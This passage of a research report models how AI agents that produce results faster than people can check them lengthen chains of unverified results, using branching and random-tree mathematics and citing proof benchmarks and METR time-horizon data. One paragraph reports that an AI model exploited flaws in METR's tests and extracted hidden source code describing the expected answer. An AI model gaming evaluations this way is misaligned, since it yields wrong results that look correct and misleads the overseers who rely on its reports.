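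If only one result in ten ever becomes a premise, the imagined field would have 1,640 built-upon results after three years, or 2,500 with weekly reuse. That is still eight to twelve times the 210 it would have had before the agents, even if every result had been used then. If only one in ten was used then too, the multiples stay at 80 and 120. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect a smaller stock of built-upon results, but not slower growth in it, unless the share of useful results falls as output rises.

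Past growth in output has tended to make citation more likely. *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions* (2008) found that the share of uncited papers depends mainly on how many references later papers supply for each paper published. When publication surged after the world wars, papers published up to two years earlier had a high chance of being cited. A sudden jump in AI output could likewise raise the chance of citation for results published just before it. But this pattern could break if most AI output is too repetitive to be useful even to other agents.

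### How soon new work is used

The systems papers from 2017 received their first citation after about nine months on average. The number still uncited fell from 1,191 at six months to 503 at a year, which implies a β of about 1.7 a year (own calculation), somewhat higher than the 1 a year assumed above. This estimate is rough. Many cited papers are not premises of the paper citing them, which makes the estimate too high, but a citation becomes visible only once the citing paper is written and released, so real use starts earlier. Most of the earliest citations were self-citations, since researchers can build on their own results without waiting for anyone to discover them.

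Researchers also use work before any journal has reviewed it. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, studied established journals, mainly in biology. The share of articles citing at least one preprint that no journal had published within two years of its posting rose to nearly 19% in the peak year. Preprints still received far fewer citations than their share of the literature would predict. Reuse did not get faster, since the median delay before a citation stayed at one and a half to two years from 2010 to 2024.

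AI agents might change that, since they can read a new result within minutes. The evidence so far is mixed. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that language models choosing references on their own pick older work than human authors do, even when the comparison excludes papers too recent for the models to know. Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), found that researchers who adopt the models cite newer and less-cited work. Both findings can be true, because a person using a model to search still chooses what to cite.

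An AI model that reads every paper may still not use them all. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed eleven models the titles and abstracts of 30 papers at a time, with invented authors and no citation counts. Without a limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30. When limited to ten, they repeatedly favoured the same papers and left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers in the pool uncited, although each had appeared about 30 times. Random choice would have left almost none uncited.

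The researchers then added the models' own papers to the pool over eleven further rounds. By the end, 39–49% of the papers shown had never been cited, compared with 38% under random choice. The limit on references in a growing literature therefore explains most of this neglect, and the models' preferences explain only a little. An agent looking for a lemma or a method has no such limit, so the uncapped result may better indicate how widely agents would use new premises.

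Agents already build on one another's work in experimental systems. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) adapts an environment called Station for questions with no clear measure of success. Six agents publish papers in an internal library and extend each other's findings. No human intervenes until the run ends, so any result they reuse during it has had no outside check. The agents often missed findings that required sustained work on earlier discoveries, which suggests that quick access to each other's papers is not enough to make them extend earlier work very far.

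EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents work on mathematical problems, shows that checking can keep pace with fast reuse. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program tests every submitted solution before it reaches a public leaderboard, where other agents can copy and improve it. By May 2026 the agents had set records on eleven problems. Here ν is at least as high as β, but only because a program can score the answers. Agents also exchange ideas on discussion boards, where posts are moderated but not mathematically tested.

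### What the flow model leaves out

In the model, all results are equally important, but in practice a few support far more later work than the rest. The median systems paper had 23 citations after five years, but seven had more than 1,000. The model also assumes that checkers choose results at random. If they concentrate on the most heavily used results, or if people check results before using them, a large backlog would do less damage than in the model.

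Results can also arrive in batches. Celik and Al-Hashimi mention more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, at different stages of verification, that OpenAI released together in October 2026. Checking a batch of 700 unchecked results would take all the imagined field's checkers more than five months. Even if they kept up on average, the batch would create a backlog, and agents could build on the new results long before it cleared.

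A lower chance of being checked may make the results themselves worse. In You and colleagues' model, authors divide their effort between making a claim true and making it look good, and the reward for appearance is proportional to the chance that nobody checks. In the imagined field that chance rises from 0.2 to 0.84, so the reward for appearance becomes 4.2 times as large. Below a certain level of checking, authors in the model put no effort into truth. Real researchers have other reasons to care about being right, so this result is better read as a pressure on them than as a forecast of their behavior.

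Finally, researchers abandon or replace many results without checking them. If they discard a fraction δ of the stock each year, the equation becomes dU/dt = λ − μ − δU, and the stock levels off at (λ − μ)/δ. If the imagined field discarded a fifth each year, its backlog would settle at 42,000 results, compared with 1,000 before the agents. But discarding a result removes only that result from the stock. Later results that depend on it still need support, and the researchers who produced them may not know it was discarded.

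## How chains of unchecked results get longer

The backlog grows with the difference between production and checking, λ − μ. The length of the chains inside it follows other rules. It depends on the order in which checkers work, on how quickly researchers build on new results, and on how many premises a result has. A field can therefore have an enormous backlog of short chains, or a modest backlog of very long ones. (The formulas for unverified depth below are own work. The results on random trees and graphs are published theorems.)

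### Checks at random

Suppose that each result has exactly one premise and that checkers have examined a random fraction v of all earlier results. A new result is itself unchecked, so its unverified depth is at least 1. With probability v its premise is a checked result, and the count stops there. Otherwise the count rises to 2, and the premise's own premise is checked with the same probability v. The probability of a depth of exactly d is

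v(1 − v)^(d − 1)

This is a geometric distribution, which also describes how many throws of a die it takes to get a six. Its mean is 1/v, or λ/μ. In the imagined field, the mean depth rises from 1.25 to 6.25 when the agents arrive. The share of long chains rises by a much larger factor. New results with a depth of three or more go from 4% of the total to 71%, and 17% of new results now have a depth of more than ten.

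Mean depth depends on the ratio of production to checking, so ten times the output with twice the checking makes it five times as large, whether the field used to check half its results or 99% of them. But the growth of the backlog depends heavily on what share of its results the field used to check. If the verified share stays at 0.16, the mean depth stays at 6.25 while the backlog keeps growing.

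The mean rises to 6.25 gradually, because a chain grows by at most one result per generation. It takes thirteen generations to reach nine-tenths of the new value, which is thirteen years if each generation takes a year and three months if each takes a week. The three-month figure assumes that checkers get to a result within a week, before anyone builds on it, which is rarely possible.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also give each result in their model a single premise so that they don't have to specify which earlier results are likely to support the same new one.

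### Checks in order of appearance

Now suppose that checkers take results in the order they appeared and reach each one after a lag L. Everything younger than L is unchecked and everything older is checked. Going back along the chain from a new result, its ancestors are τ, 2τ and 3τ old, and so on, and the count stops at the first one that is at least L old. The unverified depth is therefore about

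L/τ

rounded up to a whole number. With a two-year lag, the depth is 2 if each step takes a year and 104 if each step takes a week.

The lag stays constant only if checking keeps pace with production on average, which it doesn't in the imagined field. After t years, the checkers have checked μt results, all of which appeared in the first vt years. The newest checked result is then (1 − v)t years old, so the depth is (1 − v)t/τ and grows linearly, as the backlog does. Three years after the agents arrive, the newest checked result is two and a half years old. The depth is then 3 with yearly steps and about 131 with weekly steps, and the weekly figure rises by another 44 every year.

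The two cases can be combined. If checkers examine a random fraction v of results, but take a time L to get to them, the first L/τ results in the chain are all unchecked, and each one before those is checked with probability v. The mean depth is

L/τ + 1/v − 1

which gives these values for a two-year lag:

| | Verified share 0.8 | Verified share 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| One step a year | 2.25 | 7.25 |
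| One step a week | 104.25 | 109.25 |

The verified share accounts for most of the depth when steps are yearly but hardly matters when they are weekly. With weekly steps, checking five times as many results would shorten the average chain by only five results, while halving the verification lag would shorten it by 52. A field with fast agents could fully restore its old verified share and still have chains dozens of times longer than before.

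### Several premises each

Most results have more than one premise, so several chains lead back from each result. A result's unverified depth is the length of its longest unchecked chain, because a result is justified only if all its premises are.

*The Longest Path in the Price Model* (Evans, Calmon and Vasiliauskaite, 2019) argues that the longest path is also more informative than the shortest in citation networks. The paper cites an early work by Derek de Solla Price directly, so the shortest path between the two has one step. But most of what Evans and his colleagues used from Price's work reached them through later books and papers. In *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, Price and Evans (2025) compared ways of tracing the main line of development through more than twenty real networks. The longest path gave similar results to the established methods and was much simpler to compute.

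To count the unchecked results behind a new one, suppose that each result has m premises and that each premise is unchecked with probability 1 − v, independently of the others. Each unchecked result then leads back to an average of

m(1 − v)

further unchecked results. This is a branching process, the kind of model that also describes whether a family name dies out. If the average is below 1, the unchecked ancestry dies out after a few steps, and its expected size, counting the new result, is 1/(1 − m(1 − v)). If the average is above 1, the number of unchecked results tends to multiply with every step back until it reaches the field's foundations. The threshold between the two is

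v = 1 − 1/m

With three premises per result, the verified share has to stay above two-thirds to keep the expected number of unchecked results in a chain of dependencies finite. Counting the new result itself and all its branches, that number is 2.5 at a verified share of 0.8, 10 at 0.7, and 100 at 0.67. At a verified share of 0.16, each unchecked result leads back to 2.52 others on average, which makes about 100 unchecked results five steps back and more than 10,000 ten steps back. About 99.6% of new results would then have at least one route to the foundations with no checked result along it.

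The threshold rises with the number of premises:

| Premises per result | Verified share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | any above 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

A field that checks 80% of its work, as the imagined field did before the agents, is therefore already at the threshold if each result has five premises. Any estimate of the danger at a given verified share depends heavily on m, which is hard to measure from reference lists. In *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes*, Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2024) let the number of premises vary at random in their model of how checks remove errors.

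### Shared ancestors

The branching process counts an ancestor once for every route that leads to it. Ten steps back, it would count 10,000 unchecked results, more than the imagined field produces in a year. A real field runs out of distinct results long before that, and the number of distinct unchecked ancestors cannot exceed the unverified stock.

Counting routes can give a far larger number than counting results. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long each entry in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, would be if written out in primitive terms, with every definition and lemma repeated in full at each use. The length roughly doubled with every level of depth, and the longest entry, a theorem in algebraic geometry, came to about 10^104 terms, although the library had only 463,661 distinct elements.

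Software has the same pattern on a smaller scale. *PyPitfall* (2025) traced the dependencies of 378,573 packages written in Python and found nearly 48 million entries in their dependency trees, but only 57,767 different packages. Each one therefore appears about 830 times on average. (Much of this repetition is between the trees of different packages, so the figure overstates the sharing within a single tree.)

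Shared ancestors reduce the number of results that need checking, but they may hardly shorten the longest chain. Broutin and Fawzi (2011), in *Longest path distance in random circuits*, analysed random graphs in which each new node links to several earlier ones. Paths in such a graph often cross, but a calculation that treats them as separate still gives the right growth rate for the longest path, to a first approximation.

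### Many agents or fast agents

More output does not by itself make chains much longer. In the simplest model of a growing field, the *random recursive tree*, results arrive one at a time and each has one earlier result as its premise, chosen uniformly at random. Going back from result number n to its premise multiplies the position n by a random fraction, which lowers the natural logarithm of n by 1 on average. The chain from result n back to the first result therefore has about ln n steps.

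Devroye and Janson (2009), in *Long and short paths in uniform random recursive dags*, collect the known mathematical results for this tree. In a tree of n results, a typical result has a depth close to ln n, and the deepest has a depth close to e·ln n, where e is about 2.72. They cite Devroye (1987) and Pittel (1994) for the second limit, and the lecture notes *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) present it as Pittel's theorem. In a field with 100,000 results, the typical depth is about 11.5 and the greatest about 31. Growth to a million results adds only 2.3 to the typical depth and 6.3 to the greatest.

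The tree of results grows mostly in width. *Width and mode of the profile for some random trees of logarithmic height* places the most crowded level of a tree with n nodes close to ln n. If the number of results grows tenfold, most of them will therefore still be in levels near the old ones.

These figures count every result in the chain, verified or not, so they are upper limits on the unverified depth. If 16% of the results in a field of 100,000 were verified at random, the mean unverified depth would be about 5.4 instead of 6.25, because some chains reach the foundations before they reach a verified result (own calculation).

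Extra premises make the chains longer because they add routes back from each result, and the longest route sets the chain's length. Devroye and Janson credit Tsukiji and Xhafa with proving in 1996 that, with k premises per result, the longest path in the whole graph grows as k·e·ln n. Broutin and Fawzi later proved Devroye and Janson's conjecture that the longest path behind a typical result grows as c·ln n, where c is the larger solution of c·ln(ke/c) = 1. The table applies both formulas (the values for three premises were calculated for this report).

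| Premises per result | Longest chain behind a typical result | Longest chain in the field | Levels added by tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln n | 2.72 ln n | 2.3 typical, 6.3 longest |
| 2 | 4.31 ln n | 5.44 ln n | 9.9 typical, 12.5 longest |
| 3 | 7.08 ln n | 8.15 ln n | 16.3 typical, 18.8 longest |

The figure of 2.3 extra levels holds for results with a single premise. With three premises, a tenfold growth in output adds about sixteen levels, which is still a small increase for that much growth.

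The models also assume that all earlier results are equally likely to become premises. Researchers favour well-known work, which keeps chains shorter. In Price's model, some links go to earlier papers in proportion to their citation counts, and the rest go to papers at random. Evans and colleagues traced the path from each paper to the most recent one in its reference list, and found that the path's length depends only on the random links. The links based on popularity mostly lead to the oldest papers, so they add almost no depth. In their simulations of up to 100 million papers, the longest path also grew with the logarithm of the number of papers.

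A preference for recent work makes chains longer. If each result relies on a single premise chosen at random from the newest tenth of the literature, the typical depth is about 19·ln n, where n is the number of results, and tenfold growth in the literature adds about 44 levels (own calculation).

In the extreme case, an agent always builds on its own latest result. The depth then equals the number of rounds instead of growing logarithmically, and it doesn't depend on the number of other agents. An agent that finishes a round every week adds 52 levels a year.

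The imagined field could reach 10,000 results a year in two ways. It could have ten times as many researchers or agents, each still taking a year per step, so that no chain can grow by more than one result a year. Or it could have the same number working ten times as fast, so that a chain can grow by ten results a year. The output and the backlog are the same in both cases, so paper counts can't show whether a field is getting wider or deeper without the generation time.

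### Measured depths

Nobody appears to have measured unverified depth in any research field, because that would require a record of which results somebody has checked. Several studies have measured total depth.

The most exact data come from Lean, which records every earlier theorem and definition that a proof uses. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps these dependencies in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, as of February 2026. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a large project in which AI agents translated parts of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups, from books and papers into Lean. The project's deepest result is the Bender–Suzuki theorem.

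*Information Diffusion in Computer Science Citation Networks* (2009) measured citation paths among papers in the ACM and CiteSeer databases. Software packages are a useful comparison because a package can fail when something it depends on fails. *On the Impact of Micro-Packages* (2017) measured dependency chains in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, and *PyPitfall* did the same for Python.

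| Network | Typical depth | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, theorems and definitions (Li and colleagues) | not given | 84 |
| Mathlib, files (Li and colleagues) | not given | 153 |
| Mathlib, all elements (Aksenov and colleagues) | not given | about 300 |
| Finite groups project | median 2 | 458 |
| ACM papers, shortest paths | mean 7.60 | 32 |
| CiteSeer papers, shortest paths | mean 6.29 | 28 |
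| npm packages | mean 5.89 | 20 |
| Python packages | mean 2.3 | 23 |

The three figures for Mathlib show that depth depends heavily on what counts as a single result. Aksenov and colleagues used an earlier version of the library than Li and colleagues, but extracted the graph by different rules and got about 50% more elements. Comparing depths between fields is therefore risky, because a depth of 50 in one field may involve less reasoning than a depth of 5 in another.

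The citation figures are shortest paths, so the longest chain of citations is at least that long. But the chains of premises could be shorter, because many of the cited works may not be premises. Evans and colleagues note that authors may not have directly used some 70% of the works they cite.

In software, a few direct dependencies can bring in many indirect ones. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) found that in three large package collections, Cargo, npm and NuGet, packages with dependencies had a median of two direct ones. Yet half of these packages depended indirectly on at least 41 others in Cargo, 21 in npm and 27 in NuGet. More than half of the npm packages that no other package used had a dependency tree at least five levels deep.

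Mathlib is much shallower than the random model would predict. Its median theorem uses 21 earlier theorems and definitions. If these were chosen at random, the longest path would have about 700 levels (own calculation), but Li and colleagues found 84. Most of the links lead to a small set of basic facts that nearly every proof needs, and Lean inserts 74% of the links automatically. Links to such facts add little depth, just as citations of popular papers add little in Price's model. Mathlib is also very wide, and 119,633 of its 308,129 theorems and definitions are not yet used by any other.

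The finite groups project has only a tenth as many theorems and definitions as Mathlib, but it is more than five times as deep, even without counting the parts of Mathlib it uses. The random model would give it a longest path of about 170 (own calculation, from its average of six premises). Half of its theorems and definitions have a depth of two or less, while 1% have a depth of 378 or more. Work towards one distant theorem seems to produce a long, narrow chain with many short branches, although some of the depth comes from agents splitting proofs into small steps.

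The agents finished this work in about seven months, averaging roughly two levels a day, though they did not build them in order. Lean checked each proof, so the chain grew long without leaving any proofs unchecked. In a field without an automatic checker, a similar project could leave people with hundreds of successive steps to verify.

Such chains also limit how much extra agents can speed up the work. In the finite groups project, every depth from 342 to 360 has exactly one theorem or definition, which suggests that agents had to build this stretch almost one step at a time. On a set of test targets, running agents in parallel wherever the dependencies allowed made the work 4.2 times faster. Compiling Mathlib has a similar limit. The longest sequence of files that must be compiled one after another contains 161 files, and Li and colleagues put the possible speedup from parallel processing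 at a factor of 22.4.

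## Whether fewer errors per step make up for longer chains

Long chains do little harm if every step in them is reliable enough. Suppose that each new step is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and that a false premise always ruins whatever rests on it. A result with A unchecked steps beneath and including it is then sound with probability

(1 − ε)^A

In a chain with one premise per result, A is the unverified depth. The dosing schedule in the drug example has a depth of two, so if ε is 5%, it is sound with probability 0.90. If nobody had repeated the trial, its depth would be four and the probability 0.81. (The break-even formulas below are own work. They also assume that a check never misses an error and covers everything beneath the result, so that a checked result is always true.)

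### Random checks

When checkers examine a random fraction v of results, depths vary from one result to the next. Averaging over them gives the probability that a new result is sound:

v(1 − ε) / (1 − (1 − v)(1 − ε))

With ε at 5%, this is 0.94 in the imagined field before the agents arrive and 0.75 afterwards. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

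odds that a new result is false = (λ/μ) × ε/(1 − ε)

To offset the longer chains, agents must reduce the chance of an error in each step, ε, by the same factor by which the ratio of production to checking grows. In the imagined field that ratio rises fivefold, so ε has to fall from 5% to about 1%.

| Error rate per step | Sound before the agents | Sound after, same error rate | Error rate needed to break even |
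|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.14 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.75 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.2% |

A field whose work was already unreliable has an easier target. The top row may be roughly right for some fields, because about half of the papers the SCORE project tested with new data did not replicate.

Most of the extra errors are inherited. The fraction of false results whose own step is sound is (1 − v)(1 − ε). If ε stays at 5%, this fraction rises from 19% to 80% in the imagined field. Checking only the new step in each result would then miss four out of five false results.

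Breaking even in this sense restores the share of sound results, but the field now produces ten times as many results, so an error rate of 1% gives about 620 false ones a year, up from 62. Getting back to 62 would take an error rate of 0.1%. The share matters to someone choosing a premise, but the work of finding and withdrawing false results depends on how many there are.

### Fast agents and slow checks

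The target is much harder to reach when checkers take results in order of appearance and agents build quickly. With a two-year verification lag, shortening each step from a year to a week raises the depth from 2 to 104. At an error rate of 5% per step, the probability that a new result is sound then falls from 0.90 to 0.005. Restoring it to 0.90 requires an error rate of 0.1%, a fiftyfold reduction. The error rate ε has to fall in proportion as the depth A rises because the probability, (1 − ε)^A, is close to e^(−εA).

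Even that would not last in a field whose checkers keep falling behind. In the imagined field with weekly steps, the depth reaches about 131 after three years and 262 after six, so the error rate would have to be 0.08% at three years and 0.04% at six.

When each result has several premises, A includes the unchecked ancestors on every branch. At three premises and a verified share of 0.16, each extra generation between a result and the field's foundations multiplies A by about 2.5, and ε would have to fall by the same factor to compensate. Above the branching threshold, A keeps growing with each generation, so no fixed reduction in ε is enough.

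A cannot exceed the size of the unverified stock, but that limit is high. Suppose a new result depends, through all its branches, on a tenth of the 25,200 results in the imagined field's backlog after three years. For the new result to be sound with probability 0.94, agents could make only about one error in 40,000 results.

### Choosing when to check

So far we have assumed that researchers don't choose how many checks are done. The outlook is much better if they can check whenever they think it worthwhile.

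Suppose that a check costs as much effort as c steps and that researchers check their chain after every n steps. Checking then costs c/n per step. A chain of n steps contains an error with a probability of about nε (if this is small), and the researchers have to redo everything after the error, which is n/2 steps on average. Rework therefore costs nε/2 per step. The total of the two costs is lowest when

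n = √(2c/ε)

John Young derived the same formula in 1974 for how often a computer should save its work in case it crashes.

If a check takes as much work as two steps and ε is 1%, the best interval between checks is 20 steps, and a chain contains 0.2 errors on average when it is checked. If ε falls a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the best interval is 200 steps and the average falls to 0.02 errors, so chains are ten times longer but contain a tenth as many errors. By this argument, longer chains are a sensible response to better agents, and a rise in unverified depth is not alarming by itself.

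But c is the effort a check takes relative to a step, and agents reduce the effort per step. The expected number of errors per chain is √(2cε), so it falls only if ε falls faster than c rises. If the imagined field puts the same effort into research and into checking as before, a step takes a tenth as much effort and a check half as much. Then c rises fivefold, and ε has to fall fivefold to keep the expected number of errors per chain the same, as it does under random checks.

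If checking at the best interval requires more checks than the field's experts can carry out, the backlog determines how long the chains get. For slow laboratory tests, c is very large, because an agent that takes one step a week would have to give up 52 steps to wait for a year-long experiment.

Whoever chooses the interval may not have to redo all the work that errors waste. If authors do only a quarter of the rework and later researchers do the rest, the best interval for the authors is twice as long as the best interval for the field. The formula also assumes that an error wastes only the steps built on it. If the final step is to release a dangerous drug, or an AI system that its developers wrongly believe to be safe, the error could do far more harm than wasting research, and the best interval could be much shorter.

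### False premises that do little harm

Some assumptions behind the branching calculation must be too pessimistic, because it implies that nearly every result in a deep and lightly checked field is false, yet such fields have produced drugs and machines that work. The most doubtful assumption is that a false premise always makes the conclusion false.

Let p be the chance that it does. An error ten steps back then reaches the newest result with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.35 if p is 0.9 and only 0.001 if p is 0.5. In a long unchecked chain, the chance that a result is false no longer climbs towards one but levels off at

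ε / (1 − p(1 − ε))

This greatly changes the break-even point for the field whose depth rises from 2 to 104:

| Chance that a false premise ruins the next result (p) | False at depth 2 | False at depth 104 | Error rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 9.7% | 84% | 0.16% |
| 0.9 | 9.3% | 34% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 3.8% |

The two middle columns assume an error rate of 5%. If one false premise in ten is harmless, the required reduction falls from fiftyfold to fivefold. If half are harmless, agents hardly need to improve on 5%. The branching threshold also moves, because the number of ancestors that matter multiplies by mp(1 − v) with each step back. With three premises and a verified share of 0.16, the imagined field is below the threshold if p is less than 0.4.

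So p matters at least as much as ε, but it is much harder to measure. Estimating it would require checking the results that depended on many failed premises, as Berta and colleagues did for the quantum Stein's lemma. The value of p also depends on what counts as harm. The gap in the lemma's proof did not make the later theorems false, but those that relied on the lemma had no valid proof until researchers proved it again. So p may be low for someone who only uses a theorem's conclusion, but it is close to one for someone who needs to know that the conclusion is justified.

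### Clustered errors and misplaced trust

The formulas also treat errors as independent and equally likely everywhere. If half of all chains deal with easy problems and never go wrong, while each step in the other half fails 10% of the time, the average error rate is still 5%. This makes almost no difference at a depth of two, but at a depth of 104, half of the chains are sound instead of one in 200. Clustering of errors therefore makes long chains more likely to be sound on average. It also makes checking more effective if researchers can tell which chains are error-prone. But an error common to many chains can mislead a whole field at once, and agreement between the chains won't expose it.

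Greater trust can offset the gain from fewer errors by leading people to check less. In the odds formula, equal proportional falls in ε and v cancel almost exactly, so if agents make a tenth as many mistakes and people respond by checking a tenth as many results, a new result is about as likely to be false as before. The optimal interval would justify cutting checks only to about a third of their previous number.

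### Error rates in proofs

Mathematics allows a fairly direct measurement of how often AI agents' results are wrong, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is right. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) follows an earlier round in which Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six of ten problems. The organisers gave five systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved, in unpublished proofs of at most twelve pages. Every system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human help. About thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

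In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), two or three referees scored each answer's correctness from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct.

| System | AI models used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and four others | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
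| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous round. ProofCouncil's failures fell from three in ten to one in ten, which reduces the odds of an error by a factor of 3.9 (own calculation). This single round brought most of the fivefold improvement that the imagined field needs under random checks, although the two rounds used different problems.

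ProofCouncil is a *harness*, software that calls AI models many times and checks their work. It cost $1,888 for the ten problems, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone, so cutting the failure rate from 30% to 10% cost 52 times as much. A field could spend the money that agents save on making them more reliable, but its output would then rise by less.

This round also penalised wrong answers, to encourage systems to abstain when unsure. Siege declined five of the problems, but two of the five answers it submitted were wrong. Abstaining lowers ε only if a system can identify which of its answers are wrong, and five answers are too few to judge whether Siege could.

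Ten problems are also too few to establish a low error rate. One failure in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for the true rate (own calculation). To show with the same confidence that ε is below 1%, referees would have to check about 300 proofs without finding an error, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. The second test would take the imagined field's entire checking capacity for nearly two years, so the field would have to do a lot of checking to find out whether its agents are reliable enough to check less.

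Referees also judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. When a proof doesn't cite the work it relies on, anyone who later finds an error in that work will have a harder time tracing which other results the error affects.

### Error rates over long tasks

Much research involves long tasks other than proofs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how agents' success falls as tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of human expert work, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which its predicted success rate is 80%.

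OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a summary in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. But few of METR's tasks were that long, so the true value could have been from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR released a new version with much longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new version, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

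The pace of improvement is better established than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. No variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Successful cheating is especially harmful in a chain of results because it produces an incorrect result that looks correct.

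The philosopher Toby Ord connected METR's horizons to the formula for chains in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). METR's early data fitted a rule in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. The probability of success is then (1 − ε)^A, with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord suggested that long tasks are sequences of subtasks, and that failing any one means failing the whole task.

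If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week, Ord's rule implies that the model reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes (own calculation). An error rate of 1% on week-long tasks would require a 50% horizon of 69 working weeks, which is about 22 months away if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. An error rate of 0.1% would take about 34 months.

Later figures fit the rule only loosely. Under the rule, GPT-5's 80% horizon should have been 44 minutes, but it was 25. Data from real work deviate in the same way. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish tasks that its researchers delegate. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), between March and October 2026 the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four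 to eight hours. Under Ord's rule, the October rate for the longer tasks should have been about 0.46², or 21%.

Clustered errors would produce such deviations. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty over part of the range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Estimates of time horizons at very high reliability that rest on a constant failure rate, including the 35 minutes above, could therefore be far off. They are probably too high, because tasks that an agent always fails can be short.

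OpenAI's success rates on real work also suggest slower progress than METR's tasks do. Under Ord's rule, they imply that the failure rate per hour of work roughly halved in seven months (own calculation), about half the pace of METR's trend. The comparison is rough because the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim about the gap. Naam compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, extrapolated from METR's data. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the real-work horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the gap may come from delegated tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Even a modest number of such tasks would sharply lower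 an 80% horizon, and failures on them are weak evidence of how often the agents' finished work is wrong.

### Models that build on their own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues tested whether errors become more frequent as a chain gets longer. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every round, the models had to look up the numbers for certain words and add them to a running total. The models needed no knowledge or planning of their own, so the test isolated their ability to carry out many simple steps in a row.

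If the error rate in such a test is constant, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% extends the chain that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. But many models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier rounds. The models, including larger ones, then made more mistakes in later rounds.

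A growing error rate makes the break-even target stricter. If ε rises steadily from 0.1% at the first step to 0.3% at the 104th, the final result is sound with probability 0.81, compared with 0.90 if ε stays at 0.1% (own calculation).

Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem in Sinha and colleagues' test. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single round. Reasoning has since become standard in leading systems, and GPT-6 Astra took the First Proof test at maximum reasoning effort. This weakness is therefore probably a minor concern for the best current agents in simple arithmetic. A false premise in a published paper is harder to handle, because it comes with arguments for it and an agent may have no reason to doubt it.

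### From failed tasks to false results

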